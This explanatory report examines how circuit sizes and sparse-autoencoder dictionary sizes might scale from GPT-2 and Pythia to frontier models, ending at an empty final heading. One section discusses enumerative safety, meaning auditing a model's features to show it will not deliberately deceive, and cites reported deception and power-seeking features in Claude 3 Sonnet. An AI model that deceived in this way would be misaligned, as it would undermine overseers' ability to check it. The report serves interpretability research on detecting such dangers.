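# Extrapolating the size of neural-network explanations from small models to frontier models

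## What would it mean to reverse-engineer a whole model, and what is measured to judge whether it can be done?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Developers design a language model's training process, but training sets the numbers (weights) that determine what the model does, and nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out. Reverse-engineering the model means recovering that procedure in a form people can read and check. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing whether the descriptions are right. Under the paper's definition, researchers understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to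 achieve another practical goal such as controlling it.

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* distinguishes comprehensive analyses of small networks, trained on arithmetic and similar tasks, from studies of single narrow behaviours in larger language models. A complete account of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, would have to cover both a large network and its full range of behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn of a widening gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they work, though their survey also lists a "pragmatic" school alongside the "ambitious" one that seeks complete understanding. Anyone who wants to know how large a complete account of a frontier model would be must therefore extrapolate. Explanation size here means the number of units (heads,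 neurons, features, connections or weights) in an explanation.

### One behaviour in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification.

The model has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones, and a block of neurons, called an MLP, that transforms the information at each position. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total. The model uses the final total to compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The values that pass through these parts on a given input are called activations.

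In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran the model on 100,000 such sentences. The correct name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on the task. Presumably the scoring or the sentences differ, so even the behaviour that an explanation has to reproduce depends on how it is measured.

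Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Their circuit contains 26 attention heads, which together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. S-inhibition heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output. The team found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method they named path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, replaced the activations along one path with those from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and checked whether the correct name's lead fell.

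The team checked the result with ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero, with an average, or with its value on another input. Zero is an arbitrary choice and gave noisy results, so they used averages over sentences with three different names. These averages preserve the grammar of the sentence but erase the information about which name appeared twice. The team then ablated every head outside the circuit to measure faithfulness, which is how closely the model's behaviour matches the original when everything outside the explanation is ablated. The average lead changed by 0.46 logits out of 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the original performance.

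A circuit can score high on this measure and still be missing parts. When the team knocked out all the name mover heads, the lead fell by only 5%, because eight "backup" heads took over the job. Wang and colleagues therefore tested for completeness by removing the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. They did for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a targeted search found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09 logits, nearly the whole of the original lead. The team could not test every set, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets and each additional head doubles that number. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1 logits but was much easier to prove incomplete.

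The explanation also covers only the attention heads. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first destroyed the behaviour, and the team left the MLPs' role to future work. The sentences they studied came from 15 templates. When they inserted an extra sentence so that both names occurred twice, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and some heads behaved in ways the explanation does not cover.

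### Features, superposition and dictionaries

Attention heads are convenient units because they are already part of the architecture, but they may be the wrong ones. Sharkey and colleagues note that single heads and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse. Many researchers look instead for features, the properties of the input or computation that a model represents, usually as directions in its activations. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its position, and the position signal has the greater effect. Each signal is a plausible feature, but a list of heads does not separate them.

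If features are directions, an activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. A layer can then represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their basic model compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then computes a reconstruction x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W is a table of learned weights, b is a learned offset and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training penalises the squared error on each feature in proportion to that feature's importance.

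With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference because one active feature looks like faint activity in others, but rare features are seldom active at the same time, and the ReLU filters out some of the noise. In another experiment, a network with 40 neurons used superposition to compute absolute values for more than 40 features.

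Explanation size depends heavily on how far this packing can go. Elhage and colleagues borrow a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Under this bound, the number of features at a fixed level of rarity can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, but the number allowed per dimension rises steeply as features become rarer. Language models seem to contain very rare features. The researchers note that these models have information about some members of their team, whose names presumably occur less than once in a million tokens.

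A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to separate a model's features. It learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is called a latent, which may or may not correspond to a feature of the model, and the number of latents is the dictionary size. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract more than 4,000 interpretable units from a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model. The number of latents does not measure how many features a model has, because the researcher chooses the dictionary size. The paper's summary describes this size as a "knob" for resolution, with a small dictionary giving a coarse view of the model and a large one a finer view.

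Any given dictionary will also miss some features that the model uses. These are probably rare features, because an SAE learns from a sample of text in which they seldom appear. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the toy models themselves also represented more frequent features better, and they stored most features either almost fully or hardly at all.

### The argument for listing everything

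Elhage and colleagues had a safety purpose in mind. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explains why ordinary machine learning does not supply them: it deals in average performance over a familiar range of inputs, whereas "never" covers the worst case on unfamiliar ones. A complete list of features might help, because an examiner could then make claims about all of the model's computation and might catch dangers that nobody had thought to look for. This proposal goes by the name of enumerative safety. Set out as an argument, it runs as follows:

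1. Researchers can list every feature or mechanism in the model.
2. They can judge, for each item on the list, whether it is dangerous.
3. Nothing outside the list makes a difference to what the model does.
4. Therefore, if no item on the list is dangerous, researchers have shown that the model is free of danger.

Whether researchers can complete the list depends on the size of the explanation, and whether they have missed anything that matters depends on its faithfulness. If the listed parts reproduce 87% of a behaviour, the other 13% comes from parts they have not examined, and nothing in the argument suggests that it is harmless. Even a high average would not rule out harm, because the failures that worry safety researchers may be rare.

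Judging the items takes more work as the list grows, but judging even one is difficult. Elhage and colleagues expect any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too, so finding a "deception" feature would prove little. The useful claim would be that no such feature takes part in certain circuits. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports features for deception, power seeking and unsafe code in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. It similarly argues that the mere existence of these features should not change anyone's estimate of the danger, and that a satisfactory analysis would probably require the circuits as well. An examiner therefore needs the connections between features as well as the features themselves, which makes the list longer than a dictionary of features.

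The proposal's originators were cautious about it. Olah calls the idea "vague, highly speculative", and Elhage and colleagues say that the account would have to hold for all inputs, including those unlike the training data. The Alignment Forum essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the strategy relies on a strong version of the feature hypothesis that is probably untrue.

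### Three quantities, and what a projection has to fix

People who forecast the prospects of reverse engineering extrapolate three different quantities, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Circuit size is the number of units in an explanation of one behaviour, such as the 26 heads above. Researchers often report it as a circuit fraction, which is the number of components or edges in the circuit divided by the number in the model's graph. An edge is a connection between two components, and what counts as an edge depends on how the researcher draws the graph. Measured circuits tend to be a smaller fraction of larger models, but the fraction can fall while the number of units rises. Neither figure measures how many behaviours there are to explain.

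The dictionary size for a whole layer or a whole model is more directly relevant to enumerative safety, which requires a complete list of features. It covers representations but leaves out most of the connections between them.

To test the claim that nothing outside the list matters, researchers measure how much of the model's behaviour the explanation reproduces. For a circuit, they can report this as a percentage of the original performance. For an SAE, they can replace the real activations with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They can express this drop in performance as compute-equivalent loss, which is the training compute of a model that performs equally badly.

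A projection of any of these to frontier models has to fix five things.

- The unit. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so the indirect-object circuit takes in 18% of them. Wang and colleagues give the figure as 1.1%, because they count pairs of a head and a token position. Both numbers describe the same circuit.
- The faithfulness level, together with the kind of ablation used to measure it. A circuit that must reproduce 99% of a behaviour may need many more parts than one that must reproduce 87%.
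- The range of inputs. Fifteen sentence templates are a tiny part of what a language model can process, and one extra sentence was enough to leave the territory that the explanation covers.
- The range of model sizes. Wang and colleagues explained the behaviour in one model and took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up. There too only a few heads directly affected the output, but some of them did not attend to the two names, which suggested more complex behaviour.
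- The form of the curve. Suppose that explanation size doubles when a model becomes ten times larger. For a model 10,000 times larger than the first, a logarithmic curve through those two points predicts an explanation 5 times the original size, a power law predicts 16 times, and a straight line predicts about 1,100 times.

### Existence, discovery and use

Even a sound projection of an explanation's size may not be enough to judge whether a model can be reverse-engineered in practice. A compact explanation might exist that nobody can find, and researchers might find one that is too long to use.

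Elhage and colleagues distinguish between whether a network decomposes into features and whether researchers can find that decomposition. All the measured sizes come from explanations that researchers have found. A better method might find a smaller explanation that is equally faithful, which would mean the measured size is too high. The measured size could also be too low, because the explanation may lack parts that its test did not expose, as the 13-head circuit lacked the backup heads.

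A complete explanation could still be hard to use. Olah grants that there may be too many features for people to understand one by one, but hopes that they have some structure. Some features form families, such as neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language, and a reader who understands the pattern need not study every member. If different models share features, work on one model would also carry over to others.

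Failing that, AI systems could do the reading. Olah thinks this may be necessary but doubts whether people should trust one AI system to audit the safety of another. It is also hard to tell how well such systems do it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit and cites the heads reported in published work. The answer credits that work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. GPT-5 could produce such a description from its training data without examining GPT-2, so a test on this circuit cannot show whether an automated system would find one that nobody has published.

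## Do circuits for the same task grow as models grow?

In most measurements so far, a larger model uses more units for the same task, but those units make up a smaller fraction of the model. The evidence covers a handful of simple tasks and comes mostly from one family of models. The measured size of a circuit also depends on what researchers require of it. They usually find dozens to thousands of connections when they look for enough parts to reproduce a behaviour, but sometimes find a single attention head when they look for parts whose removal destroys the behaviour.

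### Early evidence from Chinchilla and Pythia

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used circuit analysis to study how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (weights), far more than GPT-2 small. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, describes the outcome as mixed: the standard techniques worked on the large model, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found were doing. The study is evidence that a circuit search can run at that scale, but it cannot show whether circuits grow, because that requires comparing circuits for the same task in models of several sizes.

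The Pythia models make such a comparison possible. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained these open language models on the same data at sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and saved copies, called checkpoints, along the way. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in the models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using checkpoints that spanned 300 billion tokens of training. The four tasks were indirect object identification, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

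They built circuits from attention heads and MLPs. They used a fast approximation to estimate how much removing each edge would hurt performance, then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. To test a circuit, they ablated all other edges by replacing their values with those from a contrasting input, such as the same sentence with the names swapped, which changes the right answer.

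The average number of heads and MLPs in a circuit rose with model size on all four tasks. The correlation was 0.9 for the years task, 0.72 for indirect objects and for verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. These correlations show how consistently circuit size rises with model size, but not how fast. With six models, the number of main Pythia sizes in that range, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual two-sided 5% test. Taken individually, only the correlation for the years task does. Tigges and colleagues also averaged over all checkpoints, including early ones at which the model cannot yet do the task. They note that a circuit generally means little at that stage. Pythia-70m, the smallest model, never learns indirect object identification.

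The roles of the extra parts are more informative than the correlations. On the indirect-object task, the Pythia models from 160 million parameters up follow much the same steps as GPT-2 small. At each step, heads of known types generally accounted for more than half of the measured effect. There were some differences, such as Pythia-160m's lack of the duplicate token heads found in the larger models' circuits, but the larger models mostly had more heads sharing the same roles. A list of parts can therefore grow faster than the number of ideas a reader needs to understand it, although someone would still have to check that each additional head does only its known job.

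Circuits also change during training. One head in Pythia-160m became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model's performance held steady because other heads took over. Tigges and colleagues found that circuit size stayed stable in some cases and fluctuated considerably in others, with no clear pattern by model or task. A single measurement at the end of training therefore includes some variation unrelated to model size.

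### Falling fractions and rising counts

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts needed for a projection. Its main task is copying. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The researchers searched five Pythia models with ACDC, an automated method that tests each edge in the model's computational graph and removes it if doing so changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Removed edges carry activations from a corrupted input, in which random words replace the second run of five. The researchers extracted 15 circuits from each model, using different sets of words.

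| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Edges in graph | Mean edges in circuit | Circuit fraction | Model's accuracy | Share of accuracy the circuit keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 × 8 | 1,324 | 409 | 30.9% | 49.4% | 84.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 12 × 12 | 11,467 | 1,407 | 12.3% | 95.9% | 96.2% |
| Pythia-410m | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 3,581 | 4.4% | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| Pythia-1b | 16 × 8 | 10,009 | 915 | 9.1% | 98.7% | 94.3% |
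| Pythia-1.4b | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 2,277 | 2.8% | 97.9% | 89.7% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of edges in the circuit grows by a factor of 5.6, while the whole graph grows by a factor of 61. The circuit fraction therefore falls by a factor of 11. The lower fraction doesn't mean that larger models are easier to explain, because a person reading the largest model's circuit would have more than five times as many edges to get through.

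The size of the graph follows from the architecture. If a model has L layers and h heads per layer, each layer contains n = h + 1 units, counting the MLP. Pythia runs the heads and the MLP of a layer in parallel, so a unit can pass information only to later layers. There are L(L − 1)/2 pairs of layers, with n² edges between each pair. Every unit also has one edge from the model's input and one to its output, and a final edge connects the input directly to the output:

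edges = n²L(L − 1)/2 + 2nL + 1

For Pythia-70m, n is 9 and L is 6, which gives 81 × 15 + 108 + 1 = 1,324.

The number of edges in a circuit depends on how we count the inputs to an attention head. Each head has three: queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and values, which determine what it copies. Bayat Makou and colleagues treat the three as one. Counting them separately would give Pythia-70m 3,580 edges and Pythia-1.4b 231,493. If each circuit kept the same fraction of its model's edges, the two circuits would contain about 1,100 and 6,500 edges. These counts are nearly three times those in the paper, but the circuit would grow by almost the same factor from one model to the other.

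The formula also accounts for Pythia-1b, which breaks the pattern. It has more than twice the parameters of Pythia-410m, but it has fewer layers and half as many heads in each, so its graph is an eighth of the size. Its circuit has far fewer edges than Pythia-410m's but takes up a larger fraction of its graph. Pythia-1b is wider instead, and each of its heads works with 256 numbers per token, compared with 64 in the three smaller models. An edge in Pythia-1b can carry more information than an edge in Pythia-160m, so two circuits with the same number of edges may not be equally hard to understand.

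Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b are the natural pair to compare because their graphs are identical. The larger model has the smaller circuit, with 2,277 edges against 3,581. But the two circuits do not meet the same standard, because the team chose a separate threshold for each model and used a stricter one for Pythia-410m. Its circuit keeps more of the model's accuracy and stays closer to the full model's output. The KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's and is zero when they are identical, is 0.32 for Pythia-410m and 0.56 for Pythia-1.4b.

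For one set of inputs, the paper also reports how many edges remain at neighbouring thresholds, which allows a comparison of all five models at the same threshold. In the order of the table, the circuits then have 590, 1,396, 2,073, 1,425 and 2,097 edges. The gap between Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b almost disappears. The circuits of Pythia-160m and Pythia-1b, whose full graphs are about the same size, also have similar numbers of edges. For this task, then, circuit size seems to follow the number of layers and heads more closely than the number of parameters. However, the five circuits may differ in faithfulness, because a shared threshold limits the damage from each cut but not the total damage.

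The choice of thresholds also weakens the evidence for the trend. Bayat Makou and colleagues discarded candidates that kept less than 80% of the accuracy, had too high a KL divergence, or fell outside "an expected size range for each model". A person then picked one from the rest. Their expectations about circuit size therefore helped determine the sizes they report. Moving from the threshold just looser than the chosen one to the threshold just stricter changes a circuit's size by a factor of two to three, a large part of the 5.6-fold growth across models.

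Much of that growth also comes from including Pythia-70m, which gets the copying task right only half the time, so its circuit explains a behaviour the model has only partly learned. Without Pythia-70m, the circuit grows from 1,407 edges in Pythia-160m to 2,277 in Pythia-1.4b, an increase of about 60% for almost nine times as many parameters.

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the same search on subject-verb agreement and found circuits of 30, 99, 133, 151 and 386 edges, in the same order of models. Pythia-1b fits the pattern this time, with a circuit slightly larger than Pythia-410m's even though its graph is much smaller. Thresholds again differ for the smallest and largest models, but the three in between share one, and among them the circuit grows by about half while the number of parameters grows sixfold. On this task, the number of edges in the circuit follows the number of parameters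 more closely than it follows the size of the graph, the reverse of the result for copying.

Circuit size depends about as much on the task as on the model. In Pythia-1.4b, copying takes six times as many edges as agreement, a gap roughly as large as the one between the smallest and largest models on copying. This may be partly because the agreement test is easier to pass. The model only has to rank "is" above "are" or the reverse, whereas in copying it has to rank the right word above every other word in its vocabulary.

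The search method can also affect the trend. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how many edges the attribution method used by Tigges and colleagues needed to recover half of the model's accuracy on copying. It needed 1.5 times as many edges as the ACDC circuit in Pythia-70m and five times as many in Pythia-1.4b. If the method also becomes less efficient with size on other tasks, some of the growth that Tigges and colleagues measured comes from the search method rather than the models. Other methods find even smaller circuits.

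### One behaviour, many circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mainly tested whether a circuit depends on the inputs used to find it. The team sorted words into four bands by how common they are in Pythia's training data and added a mixed control group. For each of the five conditions, they drew three fresh samples and ran the circuit search on each.

In the four larger models, rarer words tended to produce bigger circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits averaged 2,567 edges for the rarest band and 2,024 for the most common. The differences in size were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the agreement task did not show the same pattern. Circuits from different bands also contained different edges, but most of this variation came from the search itself. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from different bands shared an average of 36.6% of their combined edges, while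 two circuits from different samples within one band shared only 38.5%.

To test whether the remaining differences mattered, the team took the edges found in only one band's circuits, added them to the edges common to all five conditions, and tested the result on every band. If rare words had their own mechanism, its edges should help with rare words and do little for common ones. But the added edges helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own, depending on the model. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered essentially all of the full circuit's accuracy. The researchers conclude that the model copies rare and common words in the same way, and that the search picks among interchangeable routes.

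They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule. Circuits for the two rules overlapped little, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

Given this finding, each count in the table is the size of one adequate circuit among many, and larger models appear to have more alternatives. When the search was run three times in the same condition, 68% to 73% of edges appeared every time in Pythia-70m, but only 21% to 27% did in Pythia-1.4b. About 350 edges appear in all five Pythia-1.4b conditions, equal to 15% of the 2,277 edges in an average circuit. On their own, these shared edges recover only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy.

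A complete account would have to include the alternative routes, because the model contains all of them and may use one when another fails, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. The size of a single circuit therefore probably understates how much of the model can produce a behaviour, and the gap may grow with model size.

A circuit can also look smaller than it is under a loose test. A strict test keeps only the edges researchers selected, while a loose one keeps every outgoing edge of any component that contributes at least one selected edge. Switching from the strict test to the loose one raises the accuracy of Pythia-1.4b's common core from about 12% to about 97%, but adds only 22 percentage points for Pythia-70m. Researchers using the loose test could therefore report a core of a few hundred edges as a nearly complete explanation of copying in the larger model, even though that copying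 depends on many edges they left out.

### Counting the heads that a behaviour cannot lose

Other researchers measure circuits by removing heads until the behaviour breaks. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) does this for induction. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Xu tested models from 51 million parameters up to OLMoE 1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token.

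Xu selected heads by how much they attend to the token that should be copied. Each head's score was its attention to that token divided by the amount expected if attention were spread evenly, and heads that scored at least 50 went into the circuit. Xu then set their outputs to zero and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

In every model, Xu found a circuit of three to six heads whose removal damaged induction. Across all the capabilities in the study, circuits had 3 to 11 heads and did not appear to grow in proportion to the total number of heads. In a related task, the 51-million-parameter model had to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. Removing four heads cut its accuracy from about 96% to about 20%, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect. Six copies of this model, trained from different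 random starting points, each used different heads.

The evidence at larger sizes is less clear. In Pythia-1b, three heads pass the cutoff of 50, six pass a cutoff of 30, and eleven pass a cutoff of 10. Changing the cutoff in this one model produces the whole range that Xu reports across models and capabilities. The models with about 1 billion active parameters also performed poorly on the synthetic test before any heads were removed. Pythia-1b, OLMo 1B and OLMoE scored 4.05%, 1.00% and 4.80%, apparently the share of sequences for which the model's top prediction was right. Because these models had so little performance to lose, losing it is weak evidence that the removed heads account for induction in general, though Xu also ran tests on natural text.

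In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, Pythia-1b sees five repeated words instead of one and copies correctly 98.7% of the time. Their circuits involve about 79 of its 128 heads (62%), compared with Xu's 3 to 11. Both the tasks and the tests differ. Xu identifies heads with the expected attention pattern and shows that the behaviour suffers without them. Bayat Makou and colleagues require the circuit to perform the task while everything outside it receives corrupted activations. To pass this second test, a circuit must also contain supporting parts, including heads that prepare information for the induction heads.

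Xu's results also suggest why small circuits need not add up to a small explanation of the whole model. By one measure, 18.1% of the heads in Pythia-160m (26 heads) and 18.5% in Pythia-410m (71 heads) clearly favor the induction target. The three larger models vary more, from 4.7% to 27.3%.

### Does architecture matter more than size?

Venkatesh argues that the design of a model's attention heads predicts the shape of its circuits better than the model's size does. The study compares Pythia with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, every attention head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. Developers adopted this design to make models cheaper to run.

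Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to cut performance on each task by 80%. The factual recall figures below use only facts that every model in the family recalled correctly.

| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
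| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The contrast between the families is large, and if it holds for current models it would be good news for circuit analysis. Within Pythia, the counts show no consistent trend with model size. The induction figure for Pythia-160M means little, because that model cannot do the task. Its factual recall figure is also strange, because 135 is nearly all of the model's 144 heads. The factual recall counts also depend heavily on the choice of facts. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew, the count for Pythia-6.9B dropped from 93 to 4.

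Factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B breaks after one removal according to the paper's table, but after eight according to its text. Venkatesh claims that factual recall changes abruptly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, collapsing to a single bottleneck. If the table is right, the removal counts show no such change. A separate test does show one, with accuracy falling by 36.4% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model but by 97.2% and 92.8% in the others. But the paper describes that test inconsistently too. The text attributes the damage to removing one KV head in the first layer, while the table's caption attributes it to removing all the attention heads in that layer.

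A more basic problem is that the number of removals does not measure the size of an explanation. Removing a part can show that a behaviour depends on it, but not that the part is enough to produce the behaviour. Cutting a car's fuel line stops the engine, but the fuel line alone does not explain how the engine works. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the critical heads for both indirect objects and factual recall are in the first layer. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so removing such a head could disrupt many tasks. Venkatesh found that removing a random head from a middle layer did no harm. This control shows that not every head is critical, but it cannot show that the first-layer head is specific to the task.

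The indirect-object results support the same conclusion. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the right name's logit is normally 1.37 higher than the wrong name's. With the top head removed, the wrong name's logit is 1.03 higher. If that head had contained the whole mechanism, removing it should have made the two logits roughly equal. Other components must still be affecting them, so a full explanation would have to include those components.

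Removal counts can also be too high. When a model has backups, researchers must remove them too before performance falls, even if a few heads could do the task. A high count in Pythia may reflect redundancy, and a count of one in Qwen2.5 may reflect a shared bottleneck. Neither count is the number of parts a person would have to understand.

The head counts for Qwen2.5 and Pythia may also be in different units. In these Qwen2.5 models, six or seven query heads share one KV head, and Venkatesh notes that ablating the KV head disrupts all of them. If each removal in Qwen2.5-7B ablates a KV head, the six removals for induction could affect as many as 42 query heads, more than the 28 heads removed from Pythia-6.9B.

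The study also cannot isolate the effect of grouped-query attention, because the two model families differ in training data, training recipe and tokenization, and Venkatesh used different prompt formats for the factual questions. Venkatesh acknowledges the training differences and says that isolating the effect would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

Architecture still matters for extrapolation because, according to Venkatesh, most deployed frontier models already use grouped-query attention or something similar. The studies that measured growth in circuits large enough to reproduce a behaviour used Pythia models with standard attention and at most 2.8 billion parameters. Anyone extrapolating from the Pythia counts therefore has to assume that the trend holds for a different architecture and for much larger models.

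## How large a dictionary would a complete list of features need?

Nobody knows how many features a frontier model has, and the measured scaling laws do not give a number. They describe how an SAE's errors shrink as its dictionary grows, and in the simplest model of that process no finite dictionary is complete. The largest dictionaries described below have 12 to 15 million working latents, each for a single layer of a model released in 2023 or 2024. The Anthropic researchers who trained one of them thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list. How much larger a dictionary would have to be depends on how quickly features become rarer and whether extra latents go to new features, and there are only poor estimates of both.

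### Error curves

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs that OpenAI trained on GPT-4 and on a series of smaller models with the same design. Most earlier SAEs used a penalty during training to keep most latents inactive. Gao and colleagues instead kept the k most active latents for each token and set the rest to zero, which let them choose the number of active latents directly. They measured the squared error between the real activations and the SAE's reconstruction, and divided it by the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than guessing the average.

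For GPT-4 and a dictionary of n latents, the error followed this formula:

L(n, k) = exp(a + b ln k + c ln n + d ln k ln n) + exp(e + f ln k)

The fitted values are a = −0.50, b = 0.26, c = −0.017, d = −0.042, e = −1.32 and f = −0.085. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second depends only on k, so adding latents never removes it. With 32 active latents per token, the formula becomes:

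L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 n^−0.163 + 0.199

At 16 million latents, the first term is about 0.10 and the second about 0.20, so two thirds of the remaining error would stay however large the dictionary became. Halving the first term would take about 71 times as many latents. With 128 active latents, the second term drops only to 0.18, though halving the first term would then take 23 times as many latents instead of 71. Raising the number of active latents, k, much further does not help, because the law holds only when k is small. As k approaches the number of dimensions in the layer, reconstruction becomes trivial.

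Gao and colleagues did not at first expect a floor on the error. To explain it, they suggest that the activations may contain noise, or structure that sparse latents capture badly. If so, we cannot tell from the error curve when a list of features is complete, because missing features account for only part of the remaining error.

A falling error does not prove that the new latents are features, either. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, by having a latent for every possible activation, though such a dictionary would explain nothing. In practice, their larger dictionaries generally scored better on other tests, including one that checked whether any single latent tracked a known property of the text, such as its sentiment or language.

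### Sizes reached and what they cost

OpenAI trained its largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of activations from one layer of GPT-4. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes three SAEs that Anthropic trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many latents in large dictionaries stop activating during training. Both teams call a latent dead if it does not activate in 10 million tokens.

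| Model | Latents | Dead | Working latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Anthropic's largest dictionary was 32 times the size of its smallest but had only about 11 times as many working latents. OpenAI's dictionary was nominally half the size of Anthropic's largest but had more working latents. Gao and colleagues credit this to better initial weights and an extra training objective that trains dead latents to reconstruct some of the remaining error. Without these measures, up to 90% of their latents died.

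The test for dead latents is unreliable for rare features. A working latent for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would have about a 1% chance of activating in a sample of 10 million, so researchers would almost certainly count it as dead.

Training compute rises faster than dictionary size, because it is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, and larger dictionaries are best trained for more steps. In the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues used SAEs on a four-layer transformer to study how to divide compute between latents and steps. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that, with the best division, training loss falls roughly as a power law in compute, and that the best number of latents grows somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The April issue warns that, at sufficient scale,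 lower loss may stop corresponding to more useful features.

Gao and colleagues also doubt whether this is the right way to choose a size. A larger dictionary can reach a lower error more easily, so comparing errors across sizes is not a fair test of the latents. They therefore also trained SAEs until the SAEs stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew as about n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Compute would then grow as n^1.65, so a dictionary 100 times larger would take about 2,000 times as much compute to train. That estimate is probably too low. The researchers say the trend must break at some point, because each latent would otherwise end up with almost no examples to learn from. If training data has to grow in proportion to the dictionary, the same hundredfold increase would take 10,000 times as much compute.

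These compute figures are for one layer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* concludes that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training the model itself, and calls this untenable. The SAEs' training data also contained no text in the dialogue format used to fine-tune Claude, so the SAEs could not directly learn features that appear only in such text.

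### Larger models and more data

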